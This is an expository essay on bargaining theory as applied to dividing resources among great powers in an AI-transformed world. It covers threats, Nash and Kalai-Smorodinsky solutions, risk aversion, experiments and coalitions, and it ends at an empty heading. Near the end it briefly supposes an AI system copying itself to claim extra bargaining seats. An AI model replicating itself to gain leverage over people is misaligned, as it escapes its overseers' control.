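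Armstrong uses the default to distinguish threats from offers. A credible threat makes the other party's default worse, while a credible offer improves it. The same act can count as either, depending on what the default is. Suppose the United States says it will sell advanced chips to a country only if that country signs a treaty. This is a threat if the default is that the two countries trade freely, but an offer if the default is that each relies on its own industry. Armstrong assumes that a default exists and leaves open how to establish it, which is the hard part when the parties disagree about what each is entitled to.

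### Choosing a threat

In his 1950 account of bargaining, Nash took the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he let the parties choose it. Each party first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement, and tells the other. Each then names the utility it demands. If the two demands are jointly feasible, each party gets what it demanded; otherwise, both must carry out their threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games with delta-Rationality* (2025) keeps this requirement to carry out threats in its version of the model.

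The two linear powers in the earlier example have 100 units to divide. Each would have 40 units without a deal, so if neither makes threats, they split the total evenly. A then finds an action, such as a cyberattack on B's power grid, that would make A lose 5 units and B lose 40. If A commits to doing this unless they agree, the disagreement point moves to 35 for A and 0 for B. By the formula above, A now gets 50 + 35/2, or 67.5 units, and B gets 32.5. They still reach a deal and A never carries out the threat, but B gets 17.5 units less than it would have under the even split.

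A's share depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks. A wants to raise this difference and B wants to lower it, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game, even though the bargain itself benefits both. Making a threat raises a party's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more. Even an attack that would lose A 30 units and B 40 would raise A's share to 55. If B then finds an equally damaging threat, the split returns to 50–50, but both would now be much worse off if talks broke down.

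Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, a set of lecture notes, lists three ways to fix the disagreement point, and each gives a different answer here:

- The parties use an equilibrium that seems natural to both. If that is peaceful separation, A gets 50 units.
- They use Nash's rational threats, and A gets 67.5.
- Each uses its minmax value, the most it can be sure of when the other side does everything possible to hurt it. B can be sure of nothing. B has no way to hurt A, so A can be sure of 40 units, and A gets 70.

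The minmax method gives A more because it ignores the 5 units that A would have to spend on attacking B. This makes it better for measuring the worst that each side could do to the other than for predicting a deal.

Nash's method also has a weakness. If B refuses to pay, A's threat has already failed, and B knows that A would rather not give up 5 units to carry it out. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that the parties must carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties face each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. A party that expects to bargain again may have good reason to carry out a threat today, even at a loss.

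Advanced AI might make threats binding even in a single encounter. Forethought discusses AI systems whose owners would program them to retaliate against anyone who broke a deal, even when retaliation no longer made sense. The same kind of system could carry out A's attack on the power grid if B refused to pay.

B could also use such a system to commit itself never to give in. If A learns of this in time, A has no reason to make the threat, because A would lose 5 units and gain nothing. But if each side commits before it learns what the other has done, B's system refuses to give in and A's system attacks. A ends up with 35 units and B with none, so 65 of the 100 units they could have shared are lost. In Nash's model, rational parties never carry out their threats, so anyone who worries that threats will be carried out has to expect mistakes of this sort or failed bluffs.

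### Extortion and the value of the future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about moral trade but think threats could undo its benefits. They imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she would then use for something he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In ordinary trade, each side thinks the other's presence has made things better, or at least no worse.

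Carrying out threats could do enormous damage even if it happened rarely, because the harm done with one unit of resources may outweigh the good done with another. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. Even on views that weigh them equally, producing something terrible might take fewer resources than producing something equally good. Suppose a civilisation spends 98% of its resources on good things and 2% on carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the total value is 98 − 2, or 96% of the maximum. If it does 30 times as much harm, the total is 98 − 60, or 38%. If it does 50 times as much, the total is 98 − 100, or −2%.

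Views that put a ceiling on value are generally easy to satisfy, but carried-out threats can make outcomes much worse on these views too. For example, a view might count good and bad things separately, with all the good in the universe worth at most 100 and all the bad subtracting at most 100. A vast civilisation could reach the first limit with a small part of its resources, but another small part spent carrying out threats could reach the second limit and bring the total to zero. If the view put no limit on how bad things can get, the total could be far below zero.

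Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the main combinations, assuming that carried-out threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources. They find that a future that achieves most of its possible value is likely on only one kind of view, which puts a ceiling on value, counts goods and bads together, and doesn't give bads much extra weight. They think that if threats can be prevented, compromise also works on the other views with a ceiling, and only linear views remain a problem.

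Extortion could do harm even if nobody ever carried out a threat. People with the correct moral view, whatever it is, may be less willing than others to make threats. Moral trade depends on these people having resources to trade, but they could lose most of theirs to people with fewer scruples, just as B lost 17.5 units without an attack.

It is hard to say how much weight to put on all this. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't looked into threats in much depth, and there is little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers worry that spreading their work would make threats more likely. Still, a small probability of threats isn't enough to dismiss them. Their importance also depends on how bad the worst outcomes are compared with how good the best ones are, and people with different moral views will disagree about that.

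Laws against extortion are the obvious remedy, since they let people trade today without much fear of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it worth trying hard to prevent threats even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but they aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably did so, or that it would last. The example of A and B suggests one reason for doubt. Before either power knows which will have the better threat, each faces an even chance of getting 67.5 or 32.5 units without a ban. Parties with linear utility would be indifferent between that gamble and a ban that guaranteed them 50 units each, while parties with concave utility would prefer the ban. Once A knows it has the better threat, it will accept the ban only if B gives it at least 17.5 units, the amount it would have gained from the threat.

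## Choosing a bargaining solution and calculating the split

Once a modeller knows which deals both parties would accept, she needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is Nash's solution. Economists also use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the egalitarian solution and an asymmetric version of Nash's. Switching between these rules can shift a large part of the prize from one party to the other.

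### Four rules for one prize

Suppose A and B can divide a resource, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A has linear utility, so a share x is worth x to A. B has square-root utility, so the remaining share, 1 − x, is worth √(1 − x) to B.

| Solution | Rule | Condition it gives up | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash | Make (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) as large as possible | Monotonicity | 66.7% |
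| Asymmetric Nash | Make (u₁ − d₁)^α (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α) as large as possible | Symmetry | 50% if α is 1/3; 82.4% if α is 0.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Set (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) equal to (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 61.8% |
| Egalitarian | Set u₁ − d₁ equal to u₂ − d₂ | Independence of scale | 61.8%, or 9.5% on another scale |

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over no deal, x√(1 − x), where x is A's share. The product is largest when 1/x = 1/(2(1 − x)), which gives A two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would still accept. That maximum is 1 for both parties here, so x = √(1 − x), and A gets about 0.618.

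Monotonicity means that a party should not lose when its opportunities improve. Nash's solution can violate this. For example, two factions' best compromise might be worth 80 to each, where 100 is total control. A new technology then allows a deal worth 100 to the first faction and 76 to the second. For any given payoff to the first faction, the second can now get more than before. But the new deal has the largest product of gains, so Nash's solution selects it, and the second faction drops from 80 to 76. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both to about 80.6 by mixing the new deal with others.

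The drawback of monotonicity is that deals nobody chooses can affect the outcome. Suppose a treaty forbids A from holding more than 70% of the resource. A's share under Nash's solution stays at 66.7%, which the treaty allows. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A's best possible gain falls to 0.7 and its share drops from 61.8% to 49.7%, even though the treaty still allows 61.8%. This would be strange behaviour for an idealised reasoner, but human negotiators do compare an offer with the best they might have had. A modeller who expects this comparison has a reason to use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and she would also predict that a cap on one power's holdings pushes its share well below the cap.

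The asymmetric Nash solution gives the parties different bargaining weights, α for A and 1 − α for B. If B has twice A's weight, the two split the resource evenly, because B's extra weight offsets its more curved utility. It makes sense to use unequal weights when there is independent evidence that one side can wait longer or controls the agenda. Without such evidence, the solution explains very little, because a modeller can reproduce almost any efficient split by choosing α after the fact.

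The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, so it needs a common scale for their utilities. Without one, the split depends on the units used to measure the resource, as the table shows. If the resource is measured as 100 units and the utilities are x and √(100 − x), A gets only 9.5 units, although neither party's preferences have changed. The rule is therefore most useful to an outside judge who is willing to compare the parties' welfare, perhaps in years of healthy life. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes it as one of several normative proposals for sharing a surplus, inspired by the moral view that the worst-off should do as well as possible.

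Independence of scale has its own drawback, which the essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates with 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 each, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If they can also pay each other, the Pareto frontier becomes a straight line and both solutions divide the money equally, so Bob should take every token and give Alice $500 million. One reader objects that this treats Alice's much worse exchange rate as irrelevant. The author replies that neither can get any of the billion dollars without the other's consent, so their positions are symmetrical. Two powers dividing an AI-driven economy might have similarly unequal uses for computing power or land, so a modeller needs to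 determine whether they could pay each other before drawing the frontier.

All four rules also take the size of the prize as given. Laufer and colleagues study a case where the split affects it. One company builds a general-purpose AI model, a specialist company adapts it to a particular field, and they agree on how to share revenue before either invests. Suppose each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, and the specialist can make the same improvement at a quarter of the first company's cost. Even if the first company could dictate the terms, it would earn the most by keeping about 57% of the revenue. If it kept everything, the specialist would do no work and the first company's profit would fall by more than half.

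### How taking turns leads to Nash's solution

Nash's axioms describe the result of bargaining but not the process. Ariel Rubinstein modeled the process in 1982, and in 1986 Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky connected that model to Nash's solution. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* explains that the parties take turns making offers and want to avoid delay, either because talks may collapse after a refusal or because the parties value a later deal less.

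Let A and B have the same utilities as before, and suppose that each refusal carries a 10% chance that talks collapse and both get nothing. B will accept any offer that is at least as good as a 90% chance of making the next offer itself, and A will do the same. If A's share is x when A makes the offer and y when B makes it, then

y = 0.9x

√(1 − x) = 0.9√(1 − y)

The solution is x = 70.1% and y = 63.1%, so if A goes first, it asks for 70.1% and B accepts immediately. If the chance of collapse is only 1%, A gets 67.0% when it goes first and 66.3% when B does. As the chance of collapse approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and both figures approach 66.7%, A's share under the Nash bargaining solution.

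B accepts a third because that gives it 58% of the utility it would get from everything. Holding out for a slightly larger share would risk that utility for a small gain. A has less to lose by holding out, relative to what it could gain.

If the parties settle because delay hurts them, and one is more patient than the other, the asymmetric solution applies. Suppose both parties have linear utility, and each week of delay reduces a deal's value by 1% for A and 3% for B. When offers follow each other quickly, A gets about 75%. A company running out of money would be in B's position when negotiating with a government that can borrow cheaply.

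Binmore and his colleagues also noticed that these two stories call for different disagreement points. If the danger is that talks will collapse into a race, the disagreement point is the race. If nobody expects a collapse and both sides simply lose by waiting, it is what each side receives while the talks continue. The race then only sets a minimum, because neither side will accept a deal that is worse than racing. A modeller who uses Nash's solution for the United States and China therefore has to decide whether the risk of a race or the losses from delay would make them settle.

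### Why risk aversion usually lowers a party's share

B's disadvantage is general. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two parties divide something without any risk in the outcome, replacing one with a more risk-averse party makes the other better off, under both Nash's solution and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate both theorems in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. For example, if B had a cube-root utility function instead of a square-root one, B's share under Nash's solution would fall from a third to a quarter.

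This is because, at Nash's solution, moving a small amount of the resource from A to B raises B's gain by the same percentage as it lowers A's. If B's curve bends more sharply, the same transfer raises B's gain by a smaller percentage. Moving a small amount from B to A then increases the product of their gains, so the solution shifts in A's favour.

Rausser and Simon find that the theorem depends heavily on "more risk-averse" meaning more risk-averse about every possible gamble. They show that for any bargainer, it is possible to construct a tougher one who is more risk-averse about all gambles except those that include a breakdown or something nearly as bad. Attitudes to gambles among good outcomes don't matter in Nash's solution.

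This can mislead a modeller. Suppose one party values each of its first 60 units equally and has no use for more, while a second has square-root utility. The first would accept a sure 50 units in place of an even chance of 40 or 100, while the second would want 66.6, so the first looks more cautious. But if each bargains with a rival who has linear utility, with 100 units to divide and nothing for either side if talks fail, the first gets 50 and the second only 33, because the first is more willing to take a gamble that might leave it with nothing. A government's behaviour in ordinary trade disputes, where nobody risks losing everything, may therefore be a poor guide to how it would bargain over superintelligence.

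It is also unclear why attitudes to risk should matter when the deal itself is certain. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, note that Alvin Roth explained this by "strategic risk", the chance that talks will fail because neither side knows what the other will do, but they object that Nash's model contains no such chance. They suspect that the result comes from expected-utility theory, which uses a single curve to represent both a person's attitude to risk and how much an extra dollar is worth to her.

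Volij and Winter separate the two using economist Menahem Yaari's theory, in which people value money linearly but adjust the probabilities. Someone who treats a 50% chance as if it were 25% would accept a sure 25 units instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing, as would a party with square-root utility. But if she bargains with a linear party over 100 units, and both get nothing without a deal, she gets 50 units, while the square-root party would get 33. Under Yaari's theory, risk aversion has no effect when both parties are risk-averse and their fallback is certain. Between two risk-loving parties, the one that becomes more risk-loving gets a smaller share, the opposite of the usual prediction.

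The disagreement between the two theories matters less when the alternative to a deal is a race. If each side has an even chance of winning all 100 units, the person who adjusts probabilities values her fallback at 25 units, while her linear rival values his at 50. They split the remaining 25 equally, which gives her 37.5. The square-root party would get 36.9 from the same rival. Risk aversion lowers a party's share here under either theory because the fallback is a gamble.

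### The great-power split

In Forethought's model, the United States and China race for 10,000 units, the loser keeps 1, and both have logarithmic utility. The surplus from a deal is large at most odds, but the two powers would divide it very unevenly. If the United States has a probability p of winning and takes x units from a deal, Nash's solution maximises

(log₁₀ x − 4p) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p)).

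| US chance of winning | US share under Nash | US share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 84.9% |
| 95% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Two powers with linear utility would divide the total in proportion to their odds of winning. Under Nash's solution, the powers with logarithmic utility come within about two percentage points of that split. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, China gets 21.5% of the total, or about 2,150 units. That is 340 times the 6.3 units it would have accepted, so concave utility makes the deal very attractive to China, even though the United States gets nearly four times as much.

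China can't use such a large surplus to get more because a party with logarithmic utility cares about proportional gains. Once China has multiplied its certainty equivalent by 340, another hundred units make little difference to it. For an even split at these odds, China would need almost six times the bargaining weight of the United States. A better fallback would also raise its share. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, China's share at the same odds would rise from 21.5% to about 27.7%.

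Differences in what the two powers want can affect the split more than their chances of winning do. In the next table, each has an even chance of winning and China always has logarithmic utility, while the US utility function varies.

| US utility from r units | US share under Nash |
|---|---|
| Bounded: 1 − exp(−r/100) | 7% |
| Logarithmic: log r | 50% |
| Square root: √r | 78% |
| Linear: r | 86% |
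| Quadratic (convex): r² | 91% |

If the United States has linear utility, it takes 86% of the resources under Nash's solution and 84% under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and China gets almost 14 times its certainty equivalent. If the United States has bounded utility, it receives only about 675 units, which give it 99.9% of its maximum possible utility. Each power has reason to be pleased with these deals, but control over resources is almost as concentrated as if one of them had won the race.

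A weaker power can even get the larger share if it is much less risk-averse. Suppose the United States has logarithmic utility and an 80% chance of winning, and China has linear utility. The United States would accept anything above 1,585 units to avoid a 20% chance of ruin, while China would want at least 2,000 to give up its chance of winning. Nash's solution gives China 59%. An analyst who looked only at chips and data centres would badly misjudge the outcome if China's leader really did have linear preferences.

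These figures depend on the numbers put into the model, so their exact values are not forecasts. Under most choices of function, though, a party still gets more if it is more likely to win, would lose less if defeated, or is more willing to gamble.

### Agreeing to a lottery for everything

A bargain need not lead to shared control. Volij and Winter point out that if two parties with convex utility divide 100 units, and both get nothing without a deal, Nash's solution gives each a 50% chance of getting all 100 units, regardless of how convex their utility is.

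The odds in the lottery reflect the parties' power. Suppose the United States and China both have quadratic utility, scaled so that the whole prize is worth 1. The United States has an 80% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the prize and leave the loser with nothing. Victory is worth 0.8², or 0.64, so the fallbacks are 0.512 for the United States and 0.128 for China. They split the remaining 0.36 evenly, which gives the United States a 69% chance of winning the lottery and China a 31% chance.

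With more sharply convex utility, such as r¹⁰, the odds would be 53% to 47%. A damaged prize would be worth so little that winning the war would be hardly better than losing it, so the stronger side would lose most of its advantage. Either way, one power ends up with everything, and both consent to this arrangement because they prefer it to sharing. An outside judge with a concave valuation could reasonably object to this concentration of power, but could not say that either side had been cheated.

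Parties with concave utility may also have to draw lots for a prize they can't divide, such as the right to set the goals of a single AI system. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can be an advantage when a risky deal might leave a party worse off than no deal, because a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will agree.

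For example, suppose A and B can hold a lottery for control of a system worth 100 units, with the loser getting nothing. Without a deal, each keeps a smaller system worth 25 units. If both have linear utility, each values its fallback at 25% of victory, and Nash's solution gives them even odds. If A has square-root utility while B's stays linear, A values its fallback at √25/√100, or half as much as victory. Nash's solution then gives A a 62.5% chance of winning and B 37.5%. If the fallback were worth nothing, the lottery could not make A worse off, and the odds would be even whatever A's attitude to risk.

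Risk aversion improves a party's terms here by making it harder to persuade, but too much risk aversion rules out a deal. If both parties had square-root utility, each would need at least a 50% chance of winning just to match its fallback, so neither would gain from the lottery.

### Pretending to be less risk-averse

If risk aversion lowers a party's share of a riskless prize, parties have a reason to hide it. In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analysed a case in which two risk-averse parties divide a single good by reporting their utility functions and applying Nash's solution to the reports. Each party does best to claim linear utility (risk neutrality), whatever the other reports.

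Suppose two parties with square-root utility are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal. If both tell the truth, each gets 50. If only A claims to have linear utility, A gets 66.7. If both make this claim, each gets 50 again.

Falsely claiming to love risk can backfire, because the claim is useful only as long as nobody acts on it by offering a gamble. If A claims quadratic utility and B tells the truth, the efficient deals now include lotteries. Nash's solution becomes a 75% chance that A gets 89 units and B gets 11, and a 25% chance that B gets everything. A's true utility is the square root of its share, so this gamble is worth exactly as much to A as the sure 50 units it could have had by telling the truth.

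Even a modest lie can be dangerous in a race. If two powers with logarithmic utility and even odds both claim linear utility, their surplus of 9,800 units seems to vanish. They could still agree on an even split, but no other split would satisfy both claims. If each also claimed a 55% chance of winning, their demands would add up to 110% of the total, and an observer would conclude that no deal was possible.

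Governments reveal their attitude to risk through actions, such as rushing an untested system into service or walking out of talks, rather than by submitting utility functions. These actions harm the government that takes them if the other side isn't impressed. In some kinds of bargaining, a party may instead want to appear more risk-averse than it is. The economist Martin Osborne found this in a "war of attrition", in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first, and neither is sure how risk-averse the other is. He also found that greater risk aversion on one side can hurt the other. Whether a party should want to seem risk-averse therefore depends on how the parties bargain.

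### What happens in the laboratory

*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) is the most direct test of these predictions. Its three experiments tested whether risk aversion is a disadvantage in ordinary bargains and whether this changes when an agreement is a lottery that might turn out worse than disagreement. The results supported both predictions, but Murnighan and colleagues warn that, at the stakes they used, risk aversion may matter less than focal points, meaning divisions that stand out to both sides as natural. In the abstract of their 1985 working paper on the same experiments, they describe the support as modest.

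Risk aversion should have only a small effect at such stakes. Suppose someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility over her total wealth bargains over $20 with a person whose utility is linear, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Nash's solution gives her about a twentieth of a cent less than $10. Any effect of risk aversion that experimenters can detect over sums like these must therefore come from something other than a diminishing need for money, such as a dislike of leaving empty-handed. The outcomes in the race model differ by a factor of thousands, so the experiments are little help in estimating how large the effect would be there.

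The evidence on focal points comes from three experiments reviewed in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982). Pairs of players divided 100% of the tickets in a lottery, where each player could win only his own prize. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning his prize and otherwise got nothing. With only two possible outcomes, an expected-utility maximiser values each ticket equally, however risk-averse he is. Nash's solution therefore predicts an even division of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

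When players knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost evenly. When both knew both prizes, the agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, so the player with the smaller prize got more of the tickets. In one experiment, the prizes were $20 and $5, so equal expected winnings would have given the $5 player 80% of the tickets and each player an expected $4. The shift depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. It didn't appear when players knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth in money.

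Nash's theory cannot explain this, because knowing an opponent's prize changes neither the feasible utilities nor the disagreement point. The players seem to have wanted a fair division and needed a familiar measure of fairness. Governments dividing the gains from AI could choose among several such measures, including equal shares per country, equal shares per person and shares proportional to current output. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so equal shares per person would give it about 80% of whatever the two divided. The model gives China 21.5% when the odds are 80% in favour of the United States.

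Expectations can also sustain themselves. Roth and Schoumaker imagine a man who has bargained many times and always received 80% of the money because, unknown to him, his opponents were working for the experimenter. A new opponent who knows his record would take a risk by demanding more than 20%. In their experiment, Roth and Schoumaker manipulated what players expected of one another, and players with different expectations got different payoffs. A country that has come to expect the larger share of every agreement might therefore keep getting it after losing its military or technological lead.

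Other experiments challenge the theory's account of risk more directly. In one that Bone reports, two people had to decide who would receive a prize, with a random draw settling the matter. Pairs often chose a compromise that Nash's axioms rule out because it gives up too much. People may be willing to give something up to reach a compromise for its own sake, which would make shared control more likely than the model predicts.

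Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, had pairs negotiate a fixed payment to one player before a random draw determined the total. The other player received whatever was left and bore all the risk. Players in this risky position often got better terms in return, as Roth and Rothblum's result would suggest. But the less risk-averse among them benefited most, which the theory does not predict. Pairs also more often failed to agree when the risk was greater.

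The weaker side may also treat risk differently than the stronger one. *Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019) studies a game in which the disadvantaged player could escalate if talks failed. If they escalated, both players lost something and a random draw decided the winner. Disadvantaged players escalated more often when the result was riskier. The researchers explain this with a utility function that is convex when a person is behind, so that person would rather gamble on overtaking the other than accept a small improvement.

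If governments behave like this, logarithmic utility for both powers is the wrong choice once one of them has pulled ahead. At odds of four to one, the trailing power would demand much more than 21.5% and be more willing to fight if refused. But the participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers playing for modest sums, and a leader facing the loss of a whole country might become far more cautious. Crawford (2013) describes the questions that such experiments raise about bargaining theory as still unresolved in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*.

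## Coalitions, and joint control of one AI system

Every bargain so far has had two parties, so if either refused, there was no deal. With three or more parties, some can make a deal without the others. Nash's rule extends to any number of parties by choosing the deal with the largest product of everyone's gains. But Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, point out that economists who apply the rule consider only what each party could get by itself, and ignore what several could get by making their own deal.

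### Three parties and their alternatives

Suppose A, B and C have linear utility and can pay each other. Each would get nothing alone. A and B could secure 90 units by working together, A and C could secure 80, and B and C could secure 70. All three together could secure 120.

The product of the three gains is largest when each party gets 40. That calculation does not include the 90 units that A and B could secure on their own. Under this deal A and B get 80 between them, so they would do better to leave C out and take 45 each.

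The core is the set of deals in which no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. For a deal to be in the core here, A and B need at least 90 between them, A and C at least 80, and B and C at least 70. Each party belongs to two pairs, so adding these requirements shows that twice the total must be at least 240. The total is 120, so each pair must get exactly what it could secure on its own, and the only deal in the core is 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C.

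In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule, which pays parties for what they contribute. Imagine that the parties join one at a time in a random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the total. A adds nothing if it comes first, 90 if it joins B, 80 if it joins C, and 50 if it comes last. A party's Shapley value is its average over all the orders, which is 45 for A, 40 for B and 35 for C. No other rule meets all of these conditions:

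- The parties share out the whole total.
- Interchangeable parties get the same amount.
- A party that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Dividing two projects together gives the same result as dividing them one at a time.

These are sensible standards of fairness, but none of them prevents a group from leaving. Under the Shapley value, A and B together receive 85, so they would still leave.

How much this matters depends on what the third party adds. In the next table, the pairs can secure 90, 80 and 70 in every case, while the total for all three parties together varies. Each cell gives the amounts for A, B and C.

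| Total for all three | Nash | Shapley | Largest product within the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 36.7, 36.7, 36.7 | 41.7, 36.7, 31.7 | No deal is in the core |
| 120 | 40, 40, 40 | 45, 40, 35 | 50, 40, 30 |
| 130 | 43.3, 43.3, 43.3 | 48.3, 43.3, 38.3 | 45, 45, 40 |
| 140 | 46.7, 46.7, 46.7 | 51.7, 46.7, 41.7 | 46.7, 46.7, 46.7 |

The rule in the last column comes from *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010), which defines the solution as the deal in the core with the largest product of payoffs. The paper studies this solution with a model in which a randomly chosen player makes a proposal in each period, delay reduces payoffs, and only one team can form. Vohra and Ray derive a similar rule from axioms, most of them close to Nash's.

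Under this rule, a group's alternative matters only if it would give the group more than the agreement does, but an individual's fallback can matter even if it would give less. When the total is 140, A and B already get more than 90 together, so their option of leaving C out changes nothing. But if A could get 15 units alone, its share would rise from 46.7 to 56.7. Vohra and Ray interpret their version of the rule as an ethical principle that payoffs should be as equal as possible, with exceptions only where somebody would otherwise leave.

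Under this rule, A gets 50 units when the total is 120 but only 45 when it is 130, because the extra units allow a more equal division. A would therefore have a reason to obstruct a technology that increased the group's total.

### Whether a threat to leave is credible

Vohra and Ray drop the core's assumption that a group that leaves can divide its gains in any way it likes. In their full theory, a breakaway group has to bargain by the same rule as everyone else, so A and B would split their 90 evenly. Once A gets 45 from the full deal, it gains nothing by leaving with B. When the total is 120, A gets 45 and B and C get 37.5 each. When the total is 110, the core is empty, but there is still a deal, with 45 for A, 35 for either B or C, and 30 for the other.

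The right answer depends on whether A could commit to an unequal split. With the total at 120, A could offer B 41 of their 90 units and keep 49, leaving both better off than under Vohra and Ray's deal. The theory rules this out by assuming that B would ask for half once C had gone.

Leaving can also affect those who stay. Vohra and Ray give the example of three countries deciding how much to spend on controlling pollution, where every country benefits equally from what any of them does. If the countries are identical, full cooperation is worth 3.46 to each. If one leaves and the other two keep cooperating, the one that left gets 3.50 and the others get 2.89 each. Those two still prefer this to no cooperation, which would give each country 2.67, so the country that leaves can count on them to continue. Because any of the three could gain by leaving, no division of the gains can satisfy them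 all. The treaty shrinks to two members, even though the three would have had more in total if they had all cooperated.

In another example, three identical firms race to make a discovery. A firm that leaves the consortium alone faces the other two, which stay together and overpower it, so no single firm wants to leave. Two firms might still leave together, and the consortium prevents this by dividing its gains unequally, even though its members are identical. An agreement on AI could resemble either case. A treaty that reduced the risk of an AI disaster would also make countries outside it safer, which gives each country a reason to stay out. But a country that left a joint project to build advanced AI might have to race against all the others.

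Parties outside a deal can also lose by it. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, three players acting independently get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can cooperate and get 8 each, which cuts the third player's payoff to 5. No deal gives all three what they want if the pair insists on 8 each and the third player insists on 15. The third player's mistake is to treat 15 as its fallback without considering what the other two would do together. A middle power could make the same mistake if it benefits from the United States and China competing for its support and assumes that they always will.

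### Members who can be replaced

Suppose the owner of a large stock of chips needs a laboratory to train a powerful AI system, and either of two identical laboratories would do. The owner and one laboratory can together create 100 units of value. Including the second laboratory adds no value, and neither laboratory can create any without the chips.

Nash's rule gives each of the three a third, while the core gives the owner everything. If one laboratory got 10 units, the owner could offer the other laboratory 5 to take its place, and the owner and the second laboratory would both gain. Competition continues until neither laboratory gets anything. Under the Shapley value, the owner adds 100 units unless it is the first to join, so it gets two thirds of the total and each laboratory gets a sixth.

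The core's prediction is more realistic if the laboratories compete freely, but it changes abruptly with small changes in the number of owners or laboratories. With two identical chip owners and one laboratory, the laboratory gets everything. With two of each, the core contains every split that gives the two owners equal amounts and the two laboratories equal amounts. With one owner and two laboratories, one able to create 100 units and the other only 80, the better laboratory can get at most the difference of 20. Human groups that offered an AI system the same services would compete in the same way.

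Replaceable members can defend themselves by merging, though this doesn't always help. If the two laboratories merge, the owner has no other partner to choose, and a two-party bargain gives the laboratories 50 units to share.

### When joining forces backfires

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi described what economists now call the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three identical parties can divide 120 units, but only if all of them agree. Each gets 40. If two of them merge and bargain as one, the merged pair and the third party each get 60, which leaves each member of the pair with 30 instead of 40.

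The merging parties lose because each had a veto before, and now they have only one between them. Diminishing returns don't change the result. If two partners have square-root utility and share equally, their combined utility is also proportional to the square root of what they receive, so the merged pair still gets half.

Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming one doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but can benefit them in other situations. The example of A, B and C, with a total of 120 units, shows how. If A and B merge, they have a fallback of 90 and C has none. Splitting the remaining 30 evenly gives the merged party 105 and C 15, whereas A and B would get 90 between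 them in the core. This treats the 90 as what A and B would get if talks collapsed. If the 90 only sets a minimum for their share, they get exactly 90.

Allied countries deciding whether to negotiate over AI as a bloc should ask what the bloc could do without everyone else. Bargaining together makes sense if the bloc could build a competitive AI system of its own, but if its members' only leverage is their vetoes, they may do better to negotiate separately.

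One remedy is to give the merged pair twice the bargaining weight of the third party, so that it still gets two thirds of the total. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, gets such weights by letting each member keep the same chance of making proposals after joining a coalition. Each coalition's weight is then proportional to its size, and the paradox disappears for convex games, in which a party adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller group within it. The example of A, B and C isn't convex, because A adds 90 units to B alone but only 50 to B and C together.

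Counting members invites a different abuse, in which a party splits to gain a larger share. If one of three equal parties splits into two, and each half counts as a full party, their combined share rises from a third to a half. The Soviet Union had a similar advantage at the United Nations, where Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats. An AI system that could copy itself might claim a seat for every copy it had the computers to run. To avoid both problems, weights have to depend on something that merging and splitting don't change, such as the resources that each party brings.

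### Harsanyi's general solution

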